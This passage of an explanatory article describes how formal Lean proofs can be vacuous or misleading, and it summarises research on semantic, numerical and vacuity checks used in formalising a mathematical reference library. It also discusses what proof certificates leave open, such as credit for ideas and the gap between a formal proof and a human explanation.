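theorem next_prime (p : ℕ) (h : IsPrime p) : IsPrime (p + 2) :=
  absurd (h.2 1 (one_dvd p)).2 (Nat.ne_of_lt h.1)
```

In English, the theorem is that if p is prime, then p + 2 is also prime. This is false, since 7 is prime and 9 is not. The proof is still valid, because no number is prime under the faulty definition. The definition requires n to be greater than 1 and, because 1 divides every number, also to equal 1. The proof derives this contradiction from the hypothesis h, then uses `absurd`, which proves any statement from a contradiction, to reach the theorem's conclusion.

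Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Its list of axioms shows nothing unusual, and a reader who looks only at the theorem will think Lean has confirmed a falsehood. A theorem with correct definitions is also vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other, for example by requiring n to be both at least 3 and less than 3.

### Three checks on a reference work

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) developed a way to catch such faults while formalising the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their AI agents have stated 1,326 of the library's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 of the statements have passed verification.

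Verification can involve three checks:

- The semantic check uses language models. GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro also translates the Lean back into English, without seeing the programmers' comments, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the original.
- The numerical check picks sample values and calculates both sides of the equation.
- The vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it would prove anything, so the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The check also flags statements that Lean's simplest methods can prove at once.

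The faulty theorem about primes would fail the vacuity check, because `absurd` produces the placeholder as easily as the original conclusion.

Mei and Douglas also ran the checks on three existing collections totaling 1,339 pairs of English and Lean statements. They then had experts review the flags on statements that the collections treated as correct. The table shows the combined results.

| Check | Statements flagged | Already labelled incorrect | New faults in the Lean | New faults in the English | False alarms |
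|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 721 | 284 | 200 | 34 | 185 |
| Numerical | 173 | 120 | 15 | 37 | 4 |
| Vacuity | 39 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 21 |

Some rows do not add up, apparently because some statements have two kinds of fault and the published counts leave some flags unclassified. The semantic check found the most faults, but about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. The numerical check was almost always right, but it works only when a program can calculate both sides. The vacuity check found little, partly because two of the collections had no proofs to test.

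One English statement bounded the error of an approximation. The language-model judges accepted its Lean version, which was a faithful translation, but the numerical check found that the statement fails for eᶻ. Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of it, so in this case the check exposed an error in the original statement and saved the effort of trying to prove it.

The official library also contained errors. One equation named the wrong function, so its two sides came to 1.5982 and 0.3972 at a test point. The library's committee confirmed misprints in three equations and corrected them.

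A theorem in the chapter on Fresnel integrals, which physicists use to describe how light bends around edges, was vacuous. The original lists the zeros of one such function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase along the list. No such list exists, because the first zero would need the smallest real part, and some zeros have positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The agents had therefore proved a theorem whose hypotheses were contradictory.

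All the language-model judges accepted this translation, and of the methods tested, only the vacuity check flagged it. This is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because Mei and Douglas invented it in response to this problem, which a review of the proof had already exposed.

They also tested the whole procedure on 471 statements from their own project, of which 289 were wrong, many of them deliberately. The three checks together accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong (4.8%). GPT-5.5 alone accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). But the three checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. Accepting fewer statements does not explain the lower error rate, since discarding GPT-5.5's approvals at random would leave the share of wrong ones at about 15.7%. The checks also did better than GPT-5.5 on the two outside collections with labels,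 but by a smaller margin.

### What the certificate leaves open

Lean certifies that a theorem has a proof, but that proof may differ from the one its author wrote in English. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid assumes that one side is longer and derives a contradiction. Lean also accepts a proof that flips the triangle over and lays it on top of itself. This proof uses none of Euclid's argument, so it would pass even if Euclid had made a mistake. When Mao and colleagues formalized Euclid's proofs in Lean sentence by sentence, they found at least 52 gaps in the first three books of his *Elements*.

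A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of language models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but can't yet follow a complete argument for it on paper. Any summary a model writes for them in the meantime can contain the same errors as other prose explanations of proofs.

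The certificate also doesn't show whose ideas a proof uses. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

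A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Lean could not have caught this, because a formal proof records which theorems it depends on but not who first thought of the approach. A paper can therefore misstate the origins of its ideas even when its formal proof is valid.

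Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, writes that language models often cite poorly and may omit even work they were trained on. He argues that mathematicians who publish a model's results should provide a formal proof and write a human explanation. The formal proof makes errors less likely, and the explanation is the place to give credit.

### One statement, reviewed once

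The Riemann hypothesis suited this method unusually well. Its formal statement takes a few lines, has one accepted meaning, and uses definitions that experts had already reviewed. The same review applied to both the 17-million-line proof and the short one. Nearly all the difficulty lay in the proof, which the kernel can check.

Answering a refund question may take only a step or two of inference. The hard part is working out what the customer means, which rule applies and whether the stated facts are true, and a solver can't check any of that. The refund period, unlike Lean's three axioms, can also change with a new law.

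Mathematicians can also tolerate very low coverage, whereas few customers would accept "unknown" for long. A proof checker gives no answer to an open question until somebody finds a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was still unproved more than a century later.

A company can copy part of the mathematicians' method by having people review its rules once and then reusing them, as Amazon's researchers did with Ryanair's refund policy. But each customer brings a new question and new facts, which a language model has to translate within seconds, without experts checking the translation first.
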